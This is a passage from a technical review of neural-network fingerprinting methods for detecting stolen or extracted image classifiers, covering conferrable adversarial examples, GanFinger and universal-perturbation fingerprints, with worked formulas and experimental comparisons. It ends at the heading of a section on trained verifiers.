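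Geng and colleagues allowed every method in their comparison 200 queries. Under that limit, ADV-TRA scored 0.799 on CIFAR-10, below the 1.0 that Xu and colleagues had measured with far more images. The suspect models also differed, so the query limit may not explain the whole drop.

IrisFP depends heavily on its reference pool. When the pool held only one copy and one independent model, the AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.916 to 0.792. Geng and colleagues made the pool's copies by fine-tuning, distillation and adversarial training. They made half of the test copies with the same three alterations, changing only the random seeds, but a thief may choose an alteration that the pool doesn't contain.

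## Selecting adversarial examples that transfer only to copies

Fingerprints near the decision boundary are least reliable at identifying extracted copies. Another approach is to train copies and independent models in advance and keep the adversarial examples that fool only the copies.

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks its maker has never seen. This property, called *transferability*, makes selection necessary. If an altered photograph of a cat makes both the protected model and most independent models answer "dog", the same answer from a suspect model is hardly evidence of copying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a dishonest owner can use transferable examples as false evidence that independent models were stolen.

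How well an example transfers depends on both networks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between close relatives, such as a small and a large version of the same architecture, whereas perturbations made on an ordinarily trained network are less likely to work on a different architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer among deepfake detectors is strongly associated with shared pretraining. But *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to tell in advance whether a given example would fool an unseen network. An owner therefore has to try an example on some networks to learn which ones it fools.

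### The conferrability score

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) call an adversarial example *conferrable* if copies of the protected model give it the same wrong label as the protected model, but independent models do not. They expected such examples to exist because an independent model learns from the true labels, while an extracted copy learns from the protected model's answers, including its mistakes, and may pick up some of that model's weaknesses.

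The score for an input x and a wrong label t is

Confer(x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

where S is a set of copies, R is a set of independent models, and Transfer is the share of models in a set that give x the label t.

Suppose the owner has ten copies and ten independent models, and nine of the copies and two of the independent models label the altered cat "dog". The example transfers to 90% of copies and 20% of independent models, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. An example that fools all twenty networks scores zero, as does one that fools none. The formula gives equal weight to both kinds of error, so an example that transfers to 80% of copies and 10% of independent models also scores 0.72, even though an owner who worries more about false accusations would prefer it to the first.

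### The training loss

Gradient descent cannot raise this score directly, because a count of labels changes in jumps. Lukas and colleagues therefore replace the counts with probabilities. For each class, they average the copies' probabilities to get Surr(x) and the independent models' probabilities to get Ref(x), then compute Surr(x) × (1 − Ref(x)). A softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, converts these products into the ensemble's output, Ens(x). During the search they also set a random 30% of the networks' outputs to zero, presumably so that the example does not depend on a few of them.

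The search starts from an ordinary image x₀ and changes it into x′ to minimise

L = α H(1, max Ens(x′)) − β H(M(x₀), M(x′)) + γ H(M(x′), Surr(x′))

M is the protected model, and H is the cross-entropy, which is small when its second argument gives a high probability to the labels that are likely under its first. The α term falls as the ensemble's highest output rises, so it favours examples with a label that copies give and independent models do not. The β term favours examples that change the protected model's prediction, which makes them adversarial. The γ term keeps the copies' average prediction close to the protected model's.

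Suppose the copies give the altered cat average probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and the independent models give it 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying each of the copies' probabilities by one minus the independent models' probability gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "dog", 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for "cat" and zero for the other eight classes. The softmax turns the 0.72 into 0.186, so the α term is −ln 0.186 = 1.68. If the protected model was certain of "cat" before the change and now gives 0.05 for "cat" and 0.95 for "dog", the β term is ln 0.05 = −3.00. The γ term is 0.95 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.22. With all three weights at 1, the total is −1.10.

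The loss also appears to have a weakness. With ten classes, the α term can only vary between 2.30, when the ensemble favours no class, and 1.46, when every copy gives "dog" a probability of 1 and every independent model gives it 0. The β term has no lower limit, so the search can reduce the loss more by lowering the protected model's probability for "cat" than by separating copies from independent models. Lukas and colleagues used weights of 1 in their main experiments. In a later check, reducing β and γ to 0.1 raised the average conferrability on unseen models from 0.40 to 0.49, possibly because the β term then had less influence.

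### From reference pool to fingerprint

For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained a reference pool of 18 copies and 18 independent models, all with the protected model's architecture, ResNet20, a small image network. The copies learned from training images labelled by the protected model, and the independent models learned from the true labels. The pool contained no fine-tuned or pruned copies.

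The search runs on ordinary images and changes each pixel by at most ε. It starts without a target class, and whatever wrong label the protected model gives becomes the target. The owner balances the classes across the fingerprint.

A filter then keeps only examples whose conferrability on the pool is at least 0.95. The altered cat, at 0.72, would fail. With 18 models of each kind, an example must fool every copy and no independent model to pass, since failing to fool even one copy lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944.

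The owner then measures a suspect's matching rate on the examples that passed. Lukas and colleagues set the threshold by experiment at 63% for an ε of 0.01, 75% for 0.025 and 87% for 0.1 or more.

Larger changes fool more copies and more independent models, so the threshold has to rise. At an ε of 0.01, unseen copies matched on 85% of the examples on average and unseen independent models on 42%, giving a conferrability score of 0.49. At 0.15, the averages were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. The same examples had scored almost perfectly on the pool of 36 networks used in the search, so the search had evidently fitted them to those networks. Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool would help.

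Independent models also match far more often than they would by guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues found many pairs of similar classes in the fingerprint's labels, such as cats relabelled as dogs and cars relabelled as lorries. An independent model that misclassifies an altered cat is likely to label it a dog as well. IPGuard's points, which were pushed towards unlikely classes, matched independent models far less often.

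### Results against stolen copies

The main gain was in detecting extracted copies, which are retrained on the protected model's labels. On at most ten unseen models of each kind, conferrable examples had an AUC of 1.0, against 0.63 for IPGuard. The extracted copies gave the expected label on only 17.6% of IPGuard's points and the independent models on 16.3%, so those points barely distinguished the two groups.

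Even with conferrable examples, the matching rates of accurate copies and accurate independent models differed by only about 30 percentage points on average. This leaves much less room for error than IPGuard had on copies that kept the protected model's weights.

Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the copy fell below the threshold and still classified at least 85.55% of test images correctly, compared with 89.30% for the protected model. By that standard, the fingerprint survived four kinds of fine-tuning, retraining with other architectures, three published extraction attacks, and pruning of up to 80% of the weights. Pruning 90% made the copy too inaccurate for the attack to count. A thief without the owner's data is easier to catch, because copies extracted with a different image collection, CINIC, matched even more often than copies extracted with CIFAR-10, while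 independent models trained on CINIC matched less often.

The second test used 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with tiny images, and a more varied pool of 14 copies and 15 independent models. Retrained and extracted copies matched on 76% to 99% of the examples, fine-tuned copies on 82% to 100%, and independent models on 34% to 61%. The copy with the lowest match rate and the independent model with the highest both had different architectures from the protected model.

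A thief might also try to recognise the fingerprint queries and refuse to answer them. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones. For an ε of 0.025 or less, its AUC was only 0.67, so a service using it would have to turn away many real customers to block a few fingerprint queries. Larger changes were easier to detect, which is another reason to keep ε small.

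### When the pool does not resemble the thief's copy

The fingerprint failed when the thief trained a new network from scratch on the protected model's labels, using adversarial training throughout. At an ε of 0.025, these copies matched on only 15% of the examples, far below the 75% threshold and well below the rate for most independent models. The copies lost no accuracy, scoring 89.75%.

The method relies on copies inheriting the protected model's weaknesses, and adversarial training is designed to remove such weaknesses. *RobustBlack* (2024) cites the same effect outside fingerprinting, where adversarial examples made on ordinary networks do not transfer to adversarially trained ones. All 36 networks in the CIFAR-10 pool had ordinary training, so the search did not select for examples that would survive adversarial training. Lukas and colleagues proposed adding adversarial training to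 the process that generates the examples, but did not test this.

Transfer learning also removed the fingerprint in one setting. The thief started with a network pretrained on ImageNet32 and trained it further on CIFAR-10 images labeled by the protected model. The copy exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suspect that this was too little training to transfer the protected model's weaknesses. The fingerprint survived when the thief used CINIC images instead. It also survived when the thief had correct labels for up to half of the training images, although the matching rate fell as that share rose.

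These results suggest that the pool's architectures matter less than its training methods. A pool of only ResNet20 networks was enough to catch copies with quite different architectures, but not copies trained with a method the pool did not include.

A poor choice of independent models could also cause the opposite error, in which an innocent model is mistaken for a copy. Lukas and colleagues trained their independent models from scratch, but many companies start from the same public pretrained networks. Adversarial examples transfer more readily between deepfake detectors that share pretraining, so an innocent company's model that started from the same network as the owner's might match more often than models trained from scratch. An owner who started from a public network should include independent models built from the same network.

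### What the pool costs

In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Peng, Li and colleagues object that conferrable examples require training up to 30 models and backpropagating through them, which takes a huge amount of computation. Their count is slightly low for CIFAR-10, where the pool had 36 models. Lukas and colleagues describe the training as a one-time effort but concede that it may be impractical when training even one model is prohibitively expensive.

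Selecting the examples is a one-time effort only if the protected model never changes. After an update, the owner can reuse the independent models, because they were not derived from the protected model, but has to extract new copies and search for new examples. This is a nuisance for a small image classifier, but for a model that takes weeks to train, building a pool of dozens would take far more compute than training the protected model.

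### GanFinger

*GanFinger* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2023) speeds up the search by training a network to produce conferrable examples. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The *generator* takes a clean image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), which the owner adds to x to get x′. The *discriminator* learns to tell altered images from clean ones, and the generator learns to fool it, so the changes become hard to notice.

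The generator's loss has four parts. The first pushes the protected model towards a chosen wrong label, and the second penalises changes that the discriminator can detect. The third is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), which penalises perturbations longer than a limit c. The fourth makes the example conferrable. It is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the protected model's output and the outputs of 20 copies, minus the same average for 20 independent models. This divergence is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. If the average is 0.1 for the copies and 1.5 for the independent models, the fourth part is −1.4, and training pushes it lower. It has the largest weight, 10, and reducing that weight to 1 cut the ARUC from 0.847 to 0.684.

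Another difference from the earlier method is that GanFinger sends the suspect each clean image as well as its altered version. The score, called the accuracy-robustness distance, is

ARD = P_conf − P_ori

where P_conf is the share of altered images on which the protected model changes its answer and the suspect gives the same new answer, and P_ori is the share of clean images on which the two models disagree. A copy that matches on 93 of 100 altered images and disagrees on 4 clean ones scores 0.89. An independent model that matches on 30 and disagrees on 11 scores 0.19.

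The clean images add little to the gap. Ren and colleagues found that independent models agree with the protected model on 87% to 90% of them, so the subtraction lowers an independent model's score by only 0.10 to 0.13. The clean images mainly prevent a crude fraud in which an owner submits ordinary photographs as a fingerprint. Every competent network would match the protected model on almost 90% of those photographs, and a third party who did not know the task might accept this as proof. Requiring pairs prevents this fraud because the protected model has to give different answers to two nearly identical images. Pairs do not exclude the transferable examples that Liu and colleagues used, because those also change the answer.

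Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 186 networks: the protected model, a pool of 60 for developing the generator, and 100 copies and 25 independent models for testing. The pool had 20 copies and 20 independent models for training the generator, and ten of each for checking its output. Of the 100 test copies, 20 were fine-tuned, 5 were pruned and 75 were extracted, and 25 of the extracted ones had also gone through adversarial training.

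GanFinger's ARUC was 0.847. The best competing method scored 0.672, so conferrable examples, which were also tested, scored no higher than that. This is compatible with their AUC of 1.0, given the narrow gap between copies and independent models. The two papers' pruning results seem to conflict, since Ren and colleagues saw the scores of conferrable examples drop sharply with at most half the weights removed. But their pruning reduced accuracy more, by about nine points at 50%, whereas the copies of Lukas and colleagues had lost little more than two points at 80%.

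Adversarially trained copies scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on average, depending on their architecture. These scores may not mean the earlier failure is solved, because this attack was much weaker. The thief extracted an ordinary copy and then gave it just two rounds of adversarial training with the simple one-step method, while Lukas and colleagues had used a stronger, multi-step attack throughout training.

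GanFinger produced its fingerprint in 49 seconds, against 56,668 seconds, or almost 16 hours, for conferrable examples. Neither figure includes training the pool, and GanFinger needs a large one:

| Networks of each kind used to train the generator | ARUC |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.632 |
| 10 | 0.726 |
| 15 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 0.847 |

The ARUC was still rising at 20, so the owner saves hours on the search but still has to pay for dozens of networks.

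### What later methods kept

Later methods first generate candidate inputs from the protected model alone, then use a smaller pool of networks to select among them. AnaFP (Yang and colleagues) and IrisFP (Geng and colleagues) therefore never have to run gradients through dozens of networks at once. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) further reduces the computation needed to build a pool by adding snapshots saved during each network's training.

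Geng and colleagues also put adversarially trained copies in the pool, much as Lukas and colleagues had proposed. On adversarially trained test copies, the AUC was 0.929 for CIFAR-10 and 0.758 for CIFAR-100, but only 0.545 for Tiny-ImageNet, hardly better than guessing. These copies started from the protected model's weights, so they should be easier to recognise than the copies trained from scratch that had defeated conferrable examples. Adding adversarially trained copies to the pool evidently helps on some tasks but does not solve the problem.

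Methods that do not alter images at all pose a more basic challenge. *FBI* (2022) argues that ordinary images are enough for a fingerprint, and that making adversarial examples which are also specific to one model's copies is needlessly complex. It adds that a thief could remove any perturbation by cleaning images before classifying them, a defence that earlier papers had not considered. Godinot and colleagues use images that the protected model already misclassifies, and found that these generally did as well as adversarial queries or better. Like conferrable examples, this method relies on a copy inheriting the original's mistakes, but the owner finds the mistakes in a test set instead of training a pool of models to create them. The comparisons by Godinot, Yang, Geng and their respective colleagues all left out conferrable examples, so it remains unclear whether the extra work is ever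 worthwhile.

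## Making fingerprints from universal perturbations

Near-boundary points and conferrable examples need a separate perturbation for every image, and each image tests a small part of the decision boundary. A *universal perturbation* is a single small change that alters a network's prediction on most images. The same change must push thousands of different images across the boundary, so it depends on the boundary's overall shape. Peng and colleagues built a fingerprint from universal perturbations because they expected extracted copies to reproduce this shape more faithfully than the boundary's details.

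Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such changes for six ImageNet networks. In their definition, a vector v is universal for a classifier k if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, and P is the probability over randomly chosen images. ξ limits the length of v, and δ is the share of images that may keep their labels. With ξ at 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average ImageNet image, people could hardly see the perturbation. It still changed the labels of 82% to 90% of images that the search had not used, depending on the network.

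### Finding a universal perturbation

The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of ordinary images one by one. If adding the current v already changes an image's label, the search moves to the next image. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra perturbation that would change the label and adds that to v. Whenever v becomes longer than ξ, the search scales it down to length ξ. It repeats the pass until v changes the labels of at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images.

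Suppose each picture has two pixels and ξ is 0.75. The first picture crosses the boundary once its first pixel rises by 0.6, so v becomes (0.6, 0). The boundary near the second picture is also 0.6 away, in a similar direction, (0.8, 0.6). v already covers 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of that distance. Adding the missing 0.12 in that direction makes v about (0.70, 0.07), which moves both pictures across the boundary and has a length of 0.70, below ξ.

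If the second picture's boundary lay in the direction (0, 1) instead, the existing v would not bring the picture any closer to it. The search would have to add the full 0.6, giving (0.6, 0.6), which has length 0.85. Shortening this vector to 0.75 gives (0.53, 0.53), which moves neither picture far enough. For 100 larger pictures whose boundaries lay at right angles to one another, v would need a length of 6, ten times what a single picture needs. If the boundaries are flat, a short universal perturbation can exist only when many of them face in similar directions.

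Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images for the search, ten per class, but 500 were enough to compute a perturbation that changed the labels of more than 30% of unseen images, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in the search. Using the images in a different order produced a different perturbation, almost at right angles to the first. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, and an owner can choose among them.

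### Why one change works on most images

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a vector is called a *normal*, and its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the normals for many images, scaled them to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. They computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up along each of a series of perpendicular directions, ordered from strongest to weakest.

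The singular values fell quickly for the normals of CaffeNet, one of the ImageNet networks, but slowly for columns drawn at random. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a *subspace* with far fewer dimensions than the images have. To test whether this subspace matters, the researchers added vectors of length 2,000 to images. A vector drawn from all directions at random changed 10% of the labels. A random vector from the subspace of the 100 strongest directions changed 38%, on images not used to find the subspace. The perturbation from the full search changed 85%.

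*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned the observation into a theorem. Suppose the boundary near every image is flat and at a distance of 1, and all its normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector of length at most √(em)/δ, where e is about 2.718, changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ of the images if we can choose whether to add or subtract it. This bound grows with the square root of m, whereas the length a completely random vector needs grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

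The theorem explains only part of the effect. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, it guarantees a vector of length 82. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, so the guaranteed vector can be much longer than the perturbations that the search finds. Much of the difference comes from the boundary's curvature. In a few directions, which many images share, the boundary bends around the images, so a step in one of those directions crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary.

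The researchers estimated the shared directions for a small CIFAR-10 network from 100 images. Random vectors from the resulting subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. They worked about as well as the full search, which needed at least 2,000 images, and better than random vectors from the subspace of normals. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise reports that most of a universal perturbation's energy lies in shared directions of high curvature.

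### What an extracted copy inherits

Peng and colleagues claim that a copy's universal perturbations lie in much the same subspace as the protected model's, and that an independent model's do not. They attribute this to extraction, which trains the copy on the protected model's answers. They cite earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, which found a statistical dependence between the gradients of an extracted network and those of the original, a link that two independent networks lack.

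The claim can hold even if the boundaries differ greatly in detail. Peng and colleagues mixed pairs of images from different classes until the protected model's two highest probabilities differed by less than a millionth, which puts the mixture on the boundary. Extracted copies gave clearly unequal probabilities to their top two classes for the same mixtures, so their boundaries were in different places. This fits the finding that near-boundary points work poorly on extracted copies. A universal perturbation may still work on a copy, because it depends on the directions that many parts of the boundary face, not on the exact position of any one part.

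To test the claim directly, Peng and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. They computed as many universal perturbations for each network as a picture has pixels. A singular-value decomposition of the protected model's perturbations then gave a series of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and they measured how far the suspect's perturbations deviated from the same pattern:

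Inconsistency = Σₘ ( Σᵢ (sᵢ · dₘ)² − Σⱼ (pⱼ · dₘ)² )²

Each sᵢ is one of the suspect's perturbations, and each pⱼ is one of the protected model's. The term (sᵢ · dₘ)² is the squared length of sᵢ's component along dₘ. For each direction, the formula totals these squared lengths separately for each network and squares the difference between the two totals. It then adds up the results for all directions.

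For example, if the protected model has two perturbations, (3, 1) and (3, −1), their squared components total 9 + 9 = 18 in the first direction and 1 + 1 = 2 in the second. A copy with totals of 16 and 4 has an inconsistency of (16 − 18)² + (4 − 2)² = 8. An independent model with totals of 14.5 and 5.5 has an inconsistency of 24.5, about three times as much.

Peng and colleagues found roughly this threefold gap between independent models and copies. The gap supports their claim, but as the example shows, the perturbations don't have to be very different to produce it. The formula squares the differences, so a threefold gap means the underlying differences are typically only about 1.7 times as large.

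The claim that independent models have independent subspaces is therefore too strong, and earlier evidence also contradicts it. In the 2016 experiments, a perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five other ImageNet networks. The lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. The 2017 paper found that two CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures shared some of their strongly curved directions. An owner who only counted changed labels could easily mistake an independent model for a copy, so a useful fingerprint has to record the model's answers in more detail.

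### Querying the suspect model

Computing the inconsistency requires the suspect's own universal perturbations, and finding those requires its weights. An owner who can only send queries needs another test. Peng and colleagues take a perturbation v of the protected model, which they can compute because they have its weights, and observe how the suspect reacts to it. For images x₁ to xₙ, they define the fingerprint of a model f as

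F(f) = [f(x₁), f(x₁ + v), …, f(xₙ), f(xₙ + v)]

where f(x) is the full list of class probabilities. Suppose the protected model gives a picture a probability of 0.97 for "T-shirt", and adding v changes its answer to 0.80 for "shirt" and 0.15 for "T-shirt". A copy might go from 0.95 for "T-shirt" to 0.70 for "shirt". An independent model might stay at "T-shirt" with a lower probability, or switch to "bag". With 100 images and ten classes, a fingerprint contains 2,000 such numbers.

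The choice of images affects how much of the boundary the fingerprint covers. Peng and colleagues run the training images through the protected model and sort them into 100 clusters by their last-layer representations, using K-means, which groups nearby points around a common average. They take one image from each cluster so that the images start in different classes and, they hope, move towards different ones. The second aim may be harder to achieve, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation pushed most ImageNet images into a few dominant labels, even though the search specified no target.

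Peng and colleagues note that an owner who worries about revealing the training data can use other images of the same kind instead.

### Training an encoder to compare fingerprints

The owner must then decide whether two fingerprints, each a list of 2,000 numbers, are similar enough. Peng and colleagues train an *encoder*, a network that converts each fingerprint into a shorter vector, z. They compare two vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

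The training set comes from the protected model, five extracted copies and five independent models. To get more examples from these eleven networks, the owner draws more images from each cluster and makes 200 fingerprints per network, which Peng and colleagues call *views*. The protected model and the copies form one group, and the independent models form the other.

The training method is *contrastive learning*, which moves vectors from the same group together and vectors from different groups apart. For a fingerprint i, the loss is

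−(1/|Ψ|) Σ_μ ln( e^{sim(zᵢ, z_μ)/τ} / Σ_ν e^{sim(zᵢ, z_ν)/τ} )

Here Ψ is the set of other fingerprints in the same group, μ runs through Ψ, ν runs through all other fingerprints in the batch, sim is the cosine similarity, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, a batch might contain one fingerprint from the protected model, one from a copy and one from an independent model, with τ set to 0.5. If the protected model's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to both of the others, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training then lowers the similarity to the independent model to −0.9, the fraction rises to 6.05/(6.05 + 0.17) = 0.97 and the loss falls to 0.03.

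After training, the owner sends the images to the suspect model, encodes its fingerprints and measures their similarity to the protected model's. The owner then uses a *t-test* to compare the average similarity of 20 fingerprints from the suspect with the average for known independent models. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the suspect's true average were no higher than the independent models'. The owner flags the suspect if the p-value is below 0.05.

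Each fingerprint requires 200 queries, because the owner sends 100 images both with and without the perturbation. Twenty separate fingerprints therefore take about 4,000 queries, as many as ADV-TRA and forty times as many as IPGuard. The gap between copies and independent models stopped growing at about 70 images per fingerprint, so 2,800 queries would probably be enough.

Peng and colleagues say that 20 fingerprints identify a copy with more than 99.99% confidence. This is confidence that the suspect's average similarity exceeds the average for independent models, not that the suspect was stolen. The 20 fingerprints all come from one suspect and contain the same perturbation, so they show how that suspect behaves but not how much independent models vary. If independent models have an average similarity of 0.10, the test will also identify an independent model that averages 0.20 as a copy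 once the owner has collected enough fingerprints.

### Results on extracted copies

Peng and colleagues tested the method on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They trained each protected model on half of the training set and each independent model on an overlapping sample of the same size. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, they trained ten copies and ten independent models in each of four architectures, giving 81 networks per dataset including the protected one. For FashionMNIST, they also used three optimisation methods for each architecture, giving 241 networks. They used ten of these networks to train the encoder and the rest for testing.

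| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 241 | 81 | 81 |
| Average similarity of copies | 0.88–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Average similarity of independent models | 0.00–0.11 | 0.05–0.30 | 0.24–0.29 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| AUC of IPGuard | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The ranges cover the averages for different architectures and, on FashionMNIST, optimisers. The t-test flagged every copy at the 0.05 level. The average p-value for independent models was at least 0.16 in every architecture.

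Tiny-ImageNet was the hardest dataset, probably because the thief's copies were poor. Their accuracy was between 35% and 44%, compared with 48% for the protected model. On a different test, unfinished copies were still recognisable. Peng and colleagues stopped the extraction when the copy had reached only 0.78 on their measure of recovered performance, and its similarity was still 0.88. They suggest that a copy acquires the general shape of the boundary first and the local details later.

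Sharing training data did not make independent models look like copies. Peng and colleagues trained 20 independent FashionMNIST networks whose training data overlapped with the protected model's by 0% to 90%, and their similarity to the protected model did not rise with the overlap. An owner can therefore use the method when both companies trained on the same public dataset, which is common.

Peng and colleagues trained no independent networks with the protected model's architecture, which would have been the hardest test of uniqueness. *DeepCore* (Sun, Zhang and Li, 2024) tested the method on 21 independent networks, ten of which had that architecture. The method wrongly flagged 5% of the independent networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and missed 4% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100. These results are still good, but Yang and colleagues later measured a lower AUC of 0.850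 on CIFAR-10.

### When the service returns less information

IPGuard needs only the suspect model's top label, but the basic version of this method uses the probabilities of all classes. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with services that return only the k highest probabilities. The gap between copies and independent models was stable for k ≥ 3, which is unsurprising because the top three probabilities added up to 0.9996 on average.

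With k = 1 the gap was smaller but still present. Peng and colleagues conclude that a bare label is enough, but their experiment only limited the number of confidence values. A service that returns its highest value still reveals how confident the model is. In the earlier T-shirt example, an independent model whose confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.75 would return the same label as one that stayed at 0.96, so only the confidence value would distinguish them.

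### Universal or local perturbations

The comparison with IPGuard does not show that universal perturbations are better than local ones, because Peng and colleagues also use probabilities, thousands of queries and an encoder trained on extracted copies. Any of these could have raised the AUC.

In a fairer experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced v with a separate adversarial perturbation of about the same size for each image, and kept the clean images, the probabilities and the contrastive encoder. The similarities of copies were then less concentrated near 1, and those of independent models were less concentrated near 0. Universal perturbations thus did better, though Peng and colleagues show this only as distributions and give no AUC for the per-image perturbations.

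They also drew two-dimensional maps of the fingerprints before any encoding. With universal perturbations, the protected model, the copies and the independent models formed three separate clusters, but with local perturbations they were mixed together. Both maps come from FashionMNIST, the easiest of the three datasets.

### How much the encoder contributes

The maps suggest that the perturbation produces much of the separation between the three groups, because the clusters are already visible in the raw answers. But an owner also needs to know that a suspect's fingerprint is closer to the protected model's than an independent model's would be, and separate clusters do not guarantee this.

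Peng and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, to illustrate the difficulty. They trained it without labels showing which models were copies. Its vectors formed three clusters, but the copies did not overlap with the protected model, and the distances between clusters varied. The contrastive encoder placed the copies on top of the protected model and the independent models on the opposite side. Peng and colleagues call the contrastive encoder's contribution vital to the nearly perfect detection rate.

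They do not report the AUC without an encoder, which could be computed, for instance, from the share of images on which v changes the suspect's label to the same class. The contribution of the clean images is also unclear. An extracted copy learns to reproduce the protected model's probabilities, so it may also resemble that model on ordinary pictures, and an encoder can use this similarity whether or not v has any effect. The experiment with local perturbations rules out the clean images as the whole explanation, because both versions included them.

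Godinot and colleagues list the method under two headings, adversarial queries and queries combined with a trained detector. A trained detector's performance depends on its training examples, and the copies used to train and test the encoder came from the same extraction attack. The results therefore don't show how well the encoder would recognise copies made by a different attack.

The encoder needs ten extra networks, compared with 36 for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, and the owner never has to run gradients through them. An owner with several models may be able to reuse one encoder instead of training ten networks for each model. Peng and colleagues trained an encoder for one FashionMNIST model and applied it to a second, independent model, after computing a new universal perturbation for that model. Copies of the second model had an average similarity of 0.85, and independent models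 0.33. This gap of 0.52 is smaller than the gaps of at least 0.77 achieved on this dataset with an encoder trained for the specific model, but reusing an encoder could make the method practical for a company that updates its model often.

### Attempts to remove the fingerprint

Light changes to an extracted copy had little effect. On FashionMNIST, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned copies for ten iterations, pruned them at rates of 20% to 60%, and stored their weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. The similarity stayed above 0.88 throughout.

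Adversarial training eventually removed the fingerprint. In each iteration, the researchers made 128 adversarial examples for the copy and trained it on them. The similarity stayed at 0.99 for about 120 iterations and later dropped to 0.89. After 270 iterations, copies and independent models were indistinguishable, but the copy had lost 0.17 in utility. Peng and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for the thief, who has to damage the stolen model to hide the theft.

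The dilemma may depend on when the thief uses adversarial training. Peng and colleagues applied it only after extracting an ordinary copy, so they leave open what happens when it is used from the start. Adversarial training from the start defeated conferrable examples without reducing accuracy.

Making a network immune to every universal perturbation seems difficult. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images containing ten of its own universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of the labels, down from 94%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. But a thief has an easier task, because hiding a copy only requires changing its response to the perturbation in the owner's fingerprint.

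The queries could reveal v, because the owner sends every image twice, once with v and once without. A service that stores its queries and looks for near-duplicates could subtract one image from the other to obtain v, apart from small rounding errors. It could then subtract v from later queries before classifying them. Peng and colleagues did not test this defence. An owner could make this defence harder by spreading the pairs over different accounts, or by computing several universal perturbations and using a different one in each fingerprint, provided the encoder had learned from all of them.

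### Why the method does not carry over to graphs

A universal perturbation works for images because all images in a dataset have the same layout, so the owner can add one fixed grid of numbers to any of them. Each image is also a separate input. A *graph neural network* uses data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as research papers and their citations. It classifies a node based partly on its neighbours.

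Waheed, Duddu and Asokan (2023) say in *GrOVe* that image fingerprints are hard to adapt because of this dependence. Changing one node also affects the answers for the nodes linked to it, and making adversarial examples for graphs is already difficult. Whole graphs also differ in size, so one fixed grid of changes cannot be added to all of them. Yang and colleagues left the universal-perturbation method out of their graph experiments because its design assumes data such as images or vectors.

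*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes another form of universal attack, which searches a graph for a small set of *anchor nodes*. To make the network misclassify a chosen node, the attacker removes its existing links to the anchors and adds the missing ones. The same anchors work for nodes throughout the graph, much as one perturbation works for most images. They would make a poor fingerprint because anchors found for one model worked equally well against others, so an independent model would react to them just as a copy would.

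## Using a trained verifier, and fingerprinting graph neural networks

Counting matching labels works only if the suspect model assigns labels. A model that predicts a drug dose returns a number, and even a faithful copy might return 34.1 where the original returns 34.2. The owner would have to decide how large a difference to allow, and the right tolerance may vary from one input to the next.

The owner can instead train a *verifier*, a small model that takes the suspect's outputs and scores how likely the suspect is to be a copy. The contrastive encoder of Peng and colleagues was similar, but their queries still relied on a perturbation that pushes images across the decision boundary. With a verifier, a query can lie anywhere as long as copied and independent models respond to it differently, so those models do not need to have a decision boundary.

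### MetaV: one verifier for all the queries

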